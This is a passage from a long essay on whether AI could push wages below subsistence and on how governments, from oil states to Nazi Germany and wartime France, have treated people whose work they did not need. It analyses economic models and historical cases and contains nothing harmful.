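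An isolated town of 10,000 people would need about 2,000 hectares of cropland, or 20 square kilometres, at average yields and the world average of roughly 0.2 hectares per person. If its 4,000 households each used 900 kilowatt-hours a month, as in the American example above, its homes would draw about 5 megawatts on average. Solar panels covering around half a square kilometre could generate that much over a year, although the town would also need batteries, and more power for its farms, workshops and clinic. A 75-megawatt data centre running at full capacity uses as much electricity as the homes in 15 such towns.

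Land is still cheap in some places. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. At that price, the town's 2,000 hectares would cost about as much as a dozen houses, though Montana pasture would feed far fewer people than good cropland. People who waited until the same land was in demand for data centres might not be able to afford it, and those who had bought early would still have to pay property tax in money accepted in the AI economy.

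Food and schooling would be the easiest necessities to provide this way, and medicine the hardest. The insulin factory in the earlier example needed a million customers to keep its price at $100. If one person in a hundred needs insulin, a million customers requires a population of 100 million, or ten thousand towns of this size. Those towns would need roads, ports and payment systems to trade with each other. Whoever controlled these could still cut off the teacher's insulin without taking anyone's farmland.

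## Whether a person's work could earn less than their upkeep

A town that grew its own food and generated its own power could ignore what the AI economy paid for work. Most people own neither farmland nor a power station, so they would have to sell their work for whatever they could get. Barnett and colleagues accept that their pay might not cover their upkeep, while some economists think average wages would be higher than before. They differ mainly because they assume different resources would still be scarce once AI could do every job.

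### Gains from trade and a wage that buys food

People who think AI cannot make human work worthless usually appeal to comparative advantage, the rule behind Yudkowsky's example of two countries that trade hot dogs and buns. The rule shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not how much the weaker side ends up with.

Suppose a machine run by AI can bake 60 loaves or make 20 shirts in an hour, while a seamstress with simple tools can bake 4 loaves or make 2 shirts. The machine is faster at both, but it could bake 3 loaves in the time it takes to make a shirt, while she could bake only 2 in the time she takes to make one. She and the machine's owner therefore both gain if she sells the owner shirts for between 2 and 3 loaves each. At just under 3 loaves a shirt, she earns almost 6 loaves an hour, compared with the 4 she could bake for herself.

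If the worker needs 8 loaves to live on for each hour she works, she goes hungry even though she has a job and gains from trade. She can't earn more than 3 loaves an hour, because above that the owner would have the machine make the shirts.

She would also have gone hungry without the trade. The rule is only that trading need not leave her worse off than working alone with whatever land and tools she has. If she had a plot and an oven that let her produce 10 loaves an hour, she could turn down any offer below 10. If she rents the plot and the landlord leases it to a data centre instead, the rule still holds, but she is back to 4 loaves an hour.

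*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point from present-day evidence. Around 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished and about a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies there as much as elsewhere. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok relied on comparative advantage in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, and a reader objected that it guaranteed him work but not enough to eat. Another reader thought that Tabarrok had conceded this, and that the real disagreement was about whether AI would become so cheap to run and so easy to multiply that nobody would find it worth paying a person.

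### How far people resemble horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose earnings fell below their upkeep. They had plenty of work through the era of canals and railways, but the internal combustion engine eventually replaced them in almost every role. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the American horse population was 70 percent below its peak by 1950 and 85 percent below it by 1960. The essay concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment. A horse in 1950 presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but, as Yudkowsky points out, that did not guarantee it would earn enough to pay for its hay.

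In *What About The Horses*, Tabarrok (2025) replied that people are in a better position than horses were. More AI workers would make it profitable to build more factories and equipment, which would raise the productivity of people as well as AIs. Tabarrok also pointed out that human wages have grown despite an enormous increase in the supply of human labour, because technology and investment grew faster. Horses also could not learn a different trade, buy shares or vote. Their owners decided how many to breed, so the population figures don't measure how many horses went hungry.

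However, people are at a disadvantage because new human workers take so long to raise and train. A commenter on *What about the horses* observes that this takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. The commenter thinks engines replaced horses so completely in large part because factories could mass-produce engines.

*You are not a horse* identifies what I think both sides need to settle.

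If AI can replace a person perfectly, employers will obviously use only AI whenever it is cheaper. But this argument depends entirely on the assumption that AI will become a perfect substitute. The history of horses shows what happens when a perfect substitute arrives, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will be one.

### Barnett's argument, with numbers

Matthew Barnett assumed a perfect substitute and worked out what would follow in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. By AGI he means technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. He treats each AI worker as an addition to the labour supply and uses a standard formula for how an economy turns labour and capital into output. With land included and some illustrative numbers, the formula is:

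Y = A × T^0.1 × K^0.3 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land, K is capital such as factories and roads, and L is labour, counting people and AIs together. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = 0.6 × A × T^0.1 × K^0.3 ÷ L^0.4

More capital or better technology raises the wage, and more labour lowers it. The table starts from an hourly wage of $38, close to the American average.

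| What changes | Output | Hourly wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | 63 times as large | $2.40 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 501 times as large | $19 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, and technology doubles output | 1,002 times as large | $38 |
| Labour, capital and land grow 1,000-fold | 1,000 times as large | $38 |
| Only capital grows 1,000-fold, with AI counted as capital | 8 times as large | $303 |

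In the first row, the wage collapses because a thousand times as many workers share the same factories and roads. Barnett thinks something like this could happen because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very hard. But he calls this version of the argument imprecise, since AIs would also help build infrastructure. Tabarrok's point about investment applies here too. Each factory in the first row earns 63 times as much as before, so investors would have a strong reason to build more.

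Once capital catches up, the wage falls only by half, entirely because land is fixed. In the fourth row, where land grows as well, the wage does not change. Doubling the level of technology also cancels the loss. The last row depends on treating AI as equipment that makes people more productive, as power looms and lorries did. That is reasonable while machines still need people to run them, but AGI, as Barnett defines it, does not need people to run it.

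Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point technology must stop improving, while AIs could keep multiplying and competing for land and energy.

He also explains why wages might not stop falling at subsistence. When people are the only workers, starvation reduces their number, and the resulting shortage of labour pushes wages back up. If AIs do the same work, employers face no shortage when people die, so wages can fall to the cost of running an AI.

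Barnett guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with important decisions. His guesses were only about wages, and he remained broadly optimistic about living standards.

### What the wage would buy

A wage of $19 is about three times an upkeep of $6 for each hour worked. In the formula, the fixed supply of land would lower a $38 wage to $6 only after labour and capital had grown about a hundred-millionfold with no improvement in technology.

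But upkeep would rise above $6. When labour and capital grow a thousandfold, the rent on each acre rises about 500-fold, so anything that needs much land becomes more expensive. Suppose land accounts for a fifth of the cost of a person's food and housing. Even if farmers and builders use more machinery to save land, the new $19 wage buys only as much food and housing as $9.60 does today. If land accounts for half the cost, the wage buys only as much as $1.20 does today, which is too little to keep the worker alive.

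The harm in this example depends heavily on how much land people's upkeep requires. If they could eat food grown in tall buildings on little land, the same growth in AI would harm them much less, provided they could afford the electricity.

### Wages set by the price of compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a more hopeful conclusion about average wages in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as the knowledge needed to do all economically valuable work with compute, which in his model can include the energy and machinery for physical tasks. AGI therefore makes it possible to automate every job, but some jobs may not be worth automating.

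He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and transporting goods. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and customer support, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. As compute expands, AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may remain entirely theirs.

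Repairing pumps in a data centre is bottleneck work. Suppose that reproducing an hour of a technician's work takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $4. By doing the job herself, she frees compute worth $40, so her hour is worth $40 to an employer. A waiter in a restaurant with no machines earns less than it would cost to reproduce his work, because if he cost more, the owner would automate the job.

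Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this reasoning to a radiologist. If a task requires a lot of context, the compute it needs could be used to diagnose thousands of other scans instead, so it may be better to leave that task to her. The article warns that if compute becomes cheap enough, the minimum level that wages can fall to drops too.

This warning holds for a single occupation. If engineers can reproduce an hour of the technician's work with half a unit of compute instead of 10, that hour is worth only $2, unless she can do something else that is harder to reproduce. But if every kind of work needs half as much compute, each unit produces twice as much and is worth $8. An hour of her work then takes 5 units, so she still earns $40. In Restrepo's model, cheaper automation across the whole economy doesn't by itself drive wages to zero.

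People's share of income does fall towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. By the same estimates, the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and might eventually reach 10^54. At that point, all the brains on Earth would provide a negligible part of total computing power, and nearly all income would go to the owners of compute.

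### Why average wages might still rise

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would nevertheless earn more than they did before AGI, because they could leave the AGI economy and work as before. He assumes that the economy already produces as much as it can, so moving workers around could not raise output. Suppose 100 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could make goods worth $3,000 an hour without AI. In a competitive market, workers are paid what their work adds. If the AGI economy paid these workers only $2,500 an hour, total output would rise by $500 an hour when they left. That would contradict the assumption, so they must already be earning at least $3,000 an hour.

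The $3,000 is a total, and most of it might go to a few of the 100. The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already use a great deal. In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still be paid the value their work adds if the shareholders of AGI firms gained overwhelming political power.

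Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can replace every kind of work, because sports fans, like the audience for Trammell's concert, want to watch people. Restrepo answers a similar objection in the slides for his paper, *We Won't Be Missed*. He says that such performers compete with other entertainment, including entertainment made by AI, and that even an art that everyone valued enormously would provide growing wages for only a few people.

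### When land, energy or tools are scarce too

Restrepo's result about average wages requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. The 100 workers who leave need somewhere to farm and build, and if land is scarce, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, but he thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less confident. They say that for his result to hold again, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, and they mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit.

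Restrepo also replies that even if wages fell, the total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land. In the formula from Barnett's argument, this total does rise. In an economy of 100, people start with 60 from wages and 10 from land. After AI labour and capital grow a thousandfold, they get 30 from wages and about 5,000 from land. The average person is far richer, but a tenant who owns no land has lost half her income and faces a much higher rent.

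Scarce energy has a different effect, because AIs and people both need it. Suppose chips and robots are plentiful, and an AI can do an hour of the seamstress's work with half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. No employer will pay her more than that electricity costs. If her own food, heating and refrigeration take 5 kilowatt-hours for each hour she works, her wage covers at most a tenth of the energy she needs, whatever the price of electricity. If AI makes shirts with very little energy, she might be able to afford plenty of them, but not a warm house. If the AI needed 10 kilowatt-hours to do an hour of her work, she could cover her needs and have money left over.

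Barnett expects that AIs will eventually get more done than people with the same energy, even if their hardware is no more energy-efficient than a human body, because they would not tire or lose concentration.

Workers can also lose their tools. Suppose investors can put money into either fully automated factories or workshops where people use tools. If the factories become more profitable, investors will move money out of the workshops until the tools left there earn the same return as the factories. If tools and labour contribute equally to what a workshop makes, a tenfold rise in the return on automated factories leaves each worker with a hundredth of the tools and a tenth of the wage. This can happen even when there is no shortage of land. People who owned their workshops could keep using them, as the seamstress could if she owned her plot.

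### How suddenly wages could fall

Wages could rise for a long time before any of this happened. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. It assumes that production requires every task and that automation starts with the tasks that need the least computation and moves up.

Suppose an economy has 11 essential tasks, ten machines and one worker, who stands for the whole workforce. When machines can do five of the tasks, two machines work on each, and the worker divides her time among the other six. Her time is valuable because the shortage of it limits production. Once machines can do ten of the tasks, one machine works on each, and she does the one that remains. An extra hour of her work now adds no more to production than an extra hour of a machine's, so she earns only what a machine earns.

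In Korinek and Suh's version of this example, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent. The exact figures depend on how much capital there is and how badly production suffers when one task falls behind. The model shows that wages can collapse while some tasks still require people, but it doesn't determine whether a machine's earnings would cover a person's upkeep.

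Investment can delay the fall in wages. If there were 100 machines instead of ten, the worker would still be scarce when she had one task left, because each of the other tasks would have ten machines. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, wages collapse when AI automates many tasks at once, then recover after investment catches up. Even with such a recovery, some people might be unable to buy food in the meantime.

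Wages can rise forever if enough tasks that people can do remain too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save and invest. A society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, or slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing it could bring workers significant gains, but society would give up a growing share of output. Scarce minerals or other fixed resources worsen the outlook for wages, as in Barnett's argument.

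Restrepo expects the speed of the change to depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If compute is plentiful and engineers are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's wages, while people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large temporary premium.

Some workers who build AI's infrastructure already earn such a premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports that construction workers on data-centre projects average about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects. In the scenario, the technician and her neighbours could therefore be in very different positions for a time. But her employer would be keeping her by paying her well, and she could spend some of that pay on her neighbour's insulin.

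Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual performance gains in ordinary processors fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018, although AI chips have kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people for some of them would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

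### Jobs and pay in 2026

American employment data do not show a general collapse in the value of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment grew by about 4 percent.

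Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the first group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. They come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and the number who leave or lose their jobs has changed little.

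Base pay has hardly adjusted. In the wage models, pay falls until employers are willing to hire everyone. In practice, minimum-wage laws and custom limit how little an employer can offer, so if a beginner's work loses value, employers may not advertise the job at all. Average pay would not reflect the missing jobs, because it leaves out people who earn nothing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have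 found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

The latest US job figures are weak but not alarming. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* explains that the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year, and that the unemployment rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work. Economists suggested retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons for the decline in the labour force.

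Average hourly pay was $38.10, up 3 percent over the year, not adjusted for inflation. At the average of 34.4 hours a week, that is about $1,300 a week, several times what it costs to keep one person alive. But in Korinek and Suh's example, pay peaks just before it collapses. Falling pay for experienced people in the jobs AI does best would be a more worrying sign, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have not found it so far.

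## How governments have treated people whose work they did not need

Most people's work still pays for their upkeep, so history is the best evidence of what governments would do if it didn't. Oil states are a natural first case, because a ruler with oil can get rich without much work or tax from the population.

### Two oil states with very different records

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had oil income of slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014 (Eibl and Hertog 2023, *From Rents to Welfare*). Both were very poor in the 1970s, when each came under an autocrat who would rule for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

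The comparison favours Oman a little, because it began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea did not earn large oil revenues until the 1990s. But oil alone did not help Omanis either. Sultan Said, their ruler in the 1960s, gave 75 percent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people.

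Rebels in Dhofar, Oman's southern region, had taken up arms in 1965, partly because the country was so poor while its neighbours were growing rich. By 1968 they were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country, and a second group soon began organising in the cities. In July 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed his father with British support.

Qaboos kept fighting the rebels, but he also built schools and clinics to win over people who might join them. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil money increased his budget more than sixfold between 1973 and 1975, so he could spend 45 percent of it on security and still expand everything else.

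Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil-rich countries by default keep the money for a small circle, and share it when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. They don't expect separatists to have this effect, because better schools nationwide rarely satisfy people who want to secede. On this account, a ruler would give the retired teacher his insulin to keep him and his family from supporting a revolution.

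To see whether Oman was typical, the researchers compared oil-rich countries where such a movement appeared with a weighted mix of countries that had previously followed a similar path but had no such movement. In the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. Countries with little oil showed no consistent improvement when facing the same kind of threat, probably because they could not afford both repression and welfare.

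The enrolment result comes from only nine oil-rich countries that faced a threat. The effect also appeared only when the movement was left-wing, although there were too few religious and fascist movements for a firm conclusion. Threatened rulers also became more repressive while they built schools.

Drago and Laine warn that such rulers could return to neglecting their people, but Oman's rulers did not. The government still provides generous services, even though the country's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare is hard to take away because cutting it gives opponents something to rally around.

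### Whether oil rulers usually neglect people

Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less for their people than rulers without oil. That comparison matters most for the intelligence curse, and other researchers disagree about the answer.

Most earlier studies found that countries with more oil or minerals did worse on health and education. But many of them compared oil states with other countries of the same income, which can mislead. If oil triples a poor country's income in ten years and its child mortality falls by a third, it will seem to have done badly beside a country that took a century to reach the same income by building factories, even if its children would have fared much worse without the oil.

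In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), the economist Brock Smith instead followed countries before and after major resource discoveries since 1950. He found that, on average, income per person and education rose after a discovery and infant mortality fell, while democratic institutions weakened. This pattern is closer to relative disempowerment than to the scenario of the technician and the teacher.

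Few of these governments lived on oil alone, however, so most still had reasons to want healthy, educated people.

### Norway, and the dispute over oil and democracy

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Its sovereign wealth fund invests the oil revenue abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Three percent of that is about $9,000 per person a year, which the government spends through its ordinary budget.

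Norway's system is roughly what people who want public ownership of AI companies have in mind. But Norway has never had to manage without its workers. Most state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on people who have jobs and can vote.

Some evidence suggests that prior democracy makes a difference elsewhere too. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied democracy in 12 developing countries after their oil discoveries peaked. They reasoned that once discoveries decline, rulers have more reason to keep rivals away from what is left. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had not reached such a peak and had similar earlier levels of democracy. After the peak, democracy scores were on average 8 percent lower than in the comparison.

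India and Colombia were the only two strong democracies in the group, and neither showed a significant change. Cameroon ended at −4 on a scale from −10 to +10, while its comparison group reached 6. Two countries are too few to show that democracy protects people from the effects of oil, and some of the other cases are doubtful. Vietnam's peak, for example, came in 1975, when the communist North won the war, and the North's government had much stronger reasons than oil for not holding free elections.

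Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that it did. Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), reanalysed the same data and agreed about the period up to the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to go to rulers. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

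If oil strengthened autocrats only once they controlled the income, AI might similarly strengthen a government only if it could tax or seize the profits of the companies that owned the AI. Otherwise the companies would hold the money, and with it much of the power to decide who got help.

*Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) gives a reason to doubt the result for the period after 1980. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman would probably be provinces of Saudi Arabia if Britain, which wanted cheap and secure oil, had not protected them. The data would then contain one oil-rich monarchy on the Arabian Peninsula instead of six. British protection also helped keep the ruling families in place, so researchers may be crediting oil with what Britain did. Correcting for this makes the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies negligible.

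A newer case is Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse would predict, though a few years is a short time to judge. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, they say there is still no consensus that a political curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

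Even the researchers most convinced of the resource curse mainly describe how rulers keep power. A ruler can use oil money to stay in power by buying people's support as well as by ignoring them, so we cannot infer from a loss of democracy how many people will go without food or medicine.

### Schools, votes and the need for soldiers

Harari thought that governments schooled and vaccinated people because they needed soldiers and factory workers. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of the argument about soldiers in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers needed money, men and supplies to fight wars, and people resisted handing them over. Rulers crushed some of this resistance but also bargained, for example by giving parliaments a say over taxes. From around the time of the French Revolution, they increasingly replaced hired soldiers with mass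 armies drawn from their own populations. They then needed much more from ordinary people and had to offer more in return, including pensions, public services and eventually the vote.

If Tilly was right, an army of drones would remove one of the main reasons governments made these concessions. But *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* points out that he relied heavily on a few successful states, such as England, France and Prussia, although most of the more than 500 states and statelets in Europe in 1490 later disappeared. It cites Abramson's data on European states between 1100 and 1790, in which the typical state became smaller and small states were more likely to survive. So war did not simply favour whoever could raise the most soldiers and taxes. This weakens Tilly's account of which states survived more than his account of how rulers bargained with their people.

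The history of the vote only partly fits the argument. In 1918, near the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. The same law gave it to women only from the age of 30, and only if they or their husbands met a property qualification, which excluded most of the young women who had made the army's shells. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. Military service helped people to demand the vote, but governments could still deny it to those who had served.

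Schools are an even less certain case. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that most governments set up mass primary schooling well before they became democratic. Prussia made it compulsory in 1763, when it had very few factories. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she shows that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's 1859 civil war, the government built up schools in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that it did this to teach children to obey, rather than to satisfy their parents or train better workers.

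Eibl and Hertog, citing earlier work by Paglayan, suggest that an oil ruler might pay for schools because they can teach obedience, even though educated people could be harder to control. This partly answers Drago and Laine, since a ruler who wanted obedient subjects would have a reason to school the child in the technician's town even if robots did all the work. The answer is not very reassuring, because a chatbot might teach obedience for much less money than a school.

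The need for soldiers affected how some governments treated their people. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion et al., 2019) found that governments tended to invest more in primary education when they faced a military threat. France, for example, made primary schooling free and compulsory in the early 1880s, a decade after losing a war to Prussia.

The period after governments stopped needing mass armies is therefore a useful test. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France released its last conscripts in 2001. Neither country took away votes, closed its schools or abolished pensions. A government can evidently keep its side of Tilly's bargain after one of its original reasons for doing so has gone. But both countries still depended on their people's work and taxes, so the test doesn't show what would happen if AI ended that dependence too, as it might.

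### Why governments support pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries already spend a great deal on people who do little or no paid work. On average, OECD governments spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions and about 2 percent on benefits for people who are sick or disabled. Spending so much on people who are 85, for example, suggests that governments do not provide only for people who are useful to them.

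Governments support pensioners partly because pensioners vote. China shows what can happen without competitive elections. In the early 2020s, retired farmers and others outside formal employment there received a public pension of around 200 yuan a month on average, while retired employees of urban firms received more than 3,000. Many of the farmers had spent decades growing food for the cities.

The votes of people with severe intellectual disabilities do little to explain the care they receive. There are few such people, and some countries don't let people under guardianship vote. But their relatives can vote, and so can other people, for whom public support works like insurance in case they have a disabled child or a serious accident.

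Past contributions also matter, but mostly for how much people receive. In 2025, the average American on disability insurance, which requires a record of paid work, received about $1,580 a month. People without such a record could get at most $967 from the federal government under a separate programme, and only if they had very little income and savings. An adult disabled since birth who has never worked therefore gets less, but still gets some support. Family ties, sympathy and a sense of what people are owed seem to be enough to sustain that support.

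People would still have these motives after AGI. The technician would still have a father, and voters would still expect to grow old. Many more people would also be without useful work, so in a democracy they would become a majority and others could not outvote them.

But a family that wants the state to look after a disabled son can now threaten to vote for someone else, and some of its members often pay tax. If the state got its revenue from AI companies and elections stopped mattering, the family would still love him but would have much less influence over anyone who could help.

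### The killing of people the Nazis called "useless eaters"

Nazi Germany came closest to applying the scenario's test of usefulness. In October 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients whom they judged incurable. The regime called this "euthanasia", although the patients had not asked to die. Officials sent hospitals and asylums a form asking about each patient's diagnosis, race and length of stay, and what work the patient could do. Medical assessors then decided who would die, usually without seeing the patient. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff at six killing centres gassed about 70,000 people.

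Nazi propaganda had prepared the public for the killings by describing disabled people as "useless eaters" and by comparing the cost of an asylum patient with what a healthy family had to live on. A surviving document from the killing centre at Hartheim, in Austria, shows that officials calculated the deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years and listed the meat, bread and potatoes that the victims would no longer eat.

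Historians disagree about how far these savings motivated the killing. Götz Aly gives great weight to practical aims, such as saving money and freeing hospital beds. Maike Rotzoll, Gerrit Hohendorf and colleagues studied a sample of about 3,000 victims' files and found that a patient's ability to work was the most important factor in the selection. Patients who were useful in the kitchen or on the asylum's farm had a better chance of survival.

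Henry Friedlander, in *The Origins of Nazi Genocide* (1995), argued that the Nazis killed disabled patients mainly because of an ideology that sorted people by their supposed biological worth. German doctors had sterilised several hundred thousand people under a 1933 law, years before the war put pressure on food or hospital beds. The regime's treatment of Jewish patients also supports his argument, because from 1940 it killed them as a group, whatever their diagnosis or ability to work.

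The two explanations are compatible. Ideology made it thinkable to kill disabled people, and their usefulness then helped determine which of them died. Cost alone cannot explain the killings, because most governments that wanted to save money in the 1930s cut budgets without murdering patients. Similarly, a ruler who had no use for people because of AI would probably not have them killed unless he also had a reason to think their lives did not matter.

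Withholding food takes less resolve than gassing people. After the gassing stopped, doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and hunger. In November 1942 the Bavarian interior ministry told asylums to give better food to patients who did useful work, and to some other groups such as children who could still be taught, at the expense of the rest. Some asylums then starved the others to death on a diet of vegetables boiled in water. Historians estimate that between 200,000 and 300,000 people across German-controlled Europe died in the programme and the killings that followed it.

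About 45,000 patients in French psychiatric hospitals died of hunger and related illness during the German occupation, although no one had ordered that they be starved. The number is similar to that of patients starved in many German asylums combined. Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, in *L'Hécatombe des fous* (2007), found no plan to kill the French patients. Official rations were too small to live on. Most French people got more food through the black market or from relatives in the countryside, but patients locked in hospitals could not. After doctors raised the alarm, the government granted the patients extra food in December 1942.

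The retired teacher's situation is closer to that of the French patients than to that of the people killed in gas chambers. Nobody had decided that the patients should die. They depended entirely on a food supply that was too small, and officials were slow to notice. But occupied France was short of food, and an economy run by AI could be extremely rich. Its government could correct the same mistake at very little cost, provided someone in it noticed and cared.

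Protest also had some effect in Germany. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and badly wounded soldiers would be in danger when they came home. Hitler stopped the gassing three weeks later. Some historians think he did so mainly because the programme had reached its target of about 70,000 deaths, but he also did not want to anger soldiers' families during the war. The form also asked who visited the patient, and Aly argues that patients with attentive relatives were more likely to be spared.

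### Rulers who need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Almost everyone would be unproductive after AGI, so Galen's warning would apply to them. That might make it easier to unite people against a ruler who wanted to abandon them. But Hitler had to consider the families' anger because he needed their sons in the army and their work in the factories. A ruler with robot factories and an army of drones could ignore such anger.

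Rulers with oil have still needed soldiers. Qaboos needed Omani soldiers, British officers and, from late 1972, Iranian troops to defeat the rebels. Equatorial Guinea is perhaps the nearest precedent for a government that does not need its people. Foreign companies extract its oil offshore, and for many years President Obiang relied on Moroccan soldiers to guard him. He needed few of his own people for either money or protection, and they have fared far worse than Omanis. He has mostly neglected them, but he did not take control of the country's food and give it only to the people who serviced the oil platforms. People could still farm, fish and trade.

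A single small country like Equatorial Guinea is weak evidence, and Obiang still needed some local officials and security forces. AI could remove even that need, along with the threat of revolt that led Qaboos to build schools. Habit, law and sympathy might still protect people, as they helped to protect pensions after conscription ended. But the governments that kept paying those pensions also needed workers, and every government so far has needed something from its people.

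## Food, medicine and benefits made conditional on work or decided by software

A government that needs something from its people may still not feed all of them. When food is very short, it may give most of the food to those who work. Governments in rich countries have also made medical care depend on work, and some have let software decide who gets help. The scenario combines a work test with automated decisions, and governments have already used both.

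### Bread in besieged Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad off in September 1941 with about 2.5 million civilians inside. The authorities issued ration cards and set each person's ration according to their work. Kochina's *Blockade Diary* records that by 13 November workers got about 300 grams of bread a day, while clerks, dependants and children got half as much. A week later the ration fell again, to 250 grams for workers and, according to Andrews on History.com, 125 grams for children, the elderly and the unemployed.

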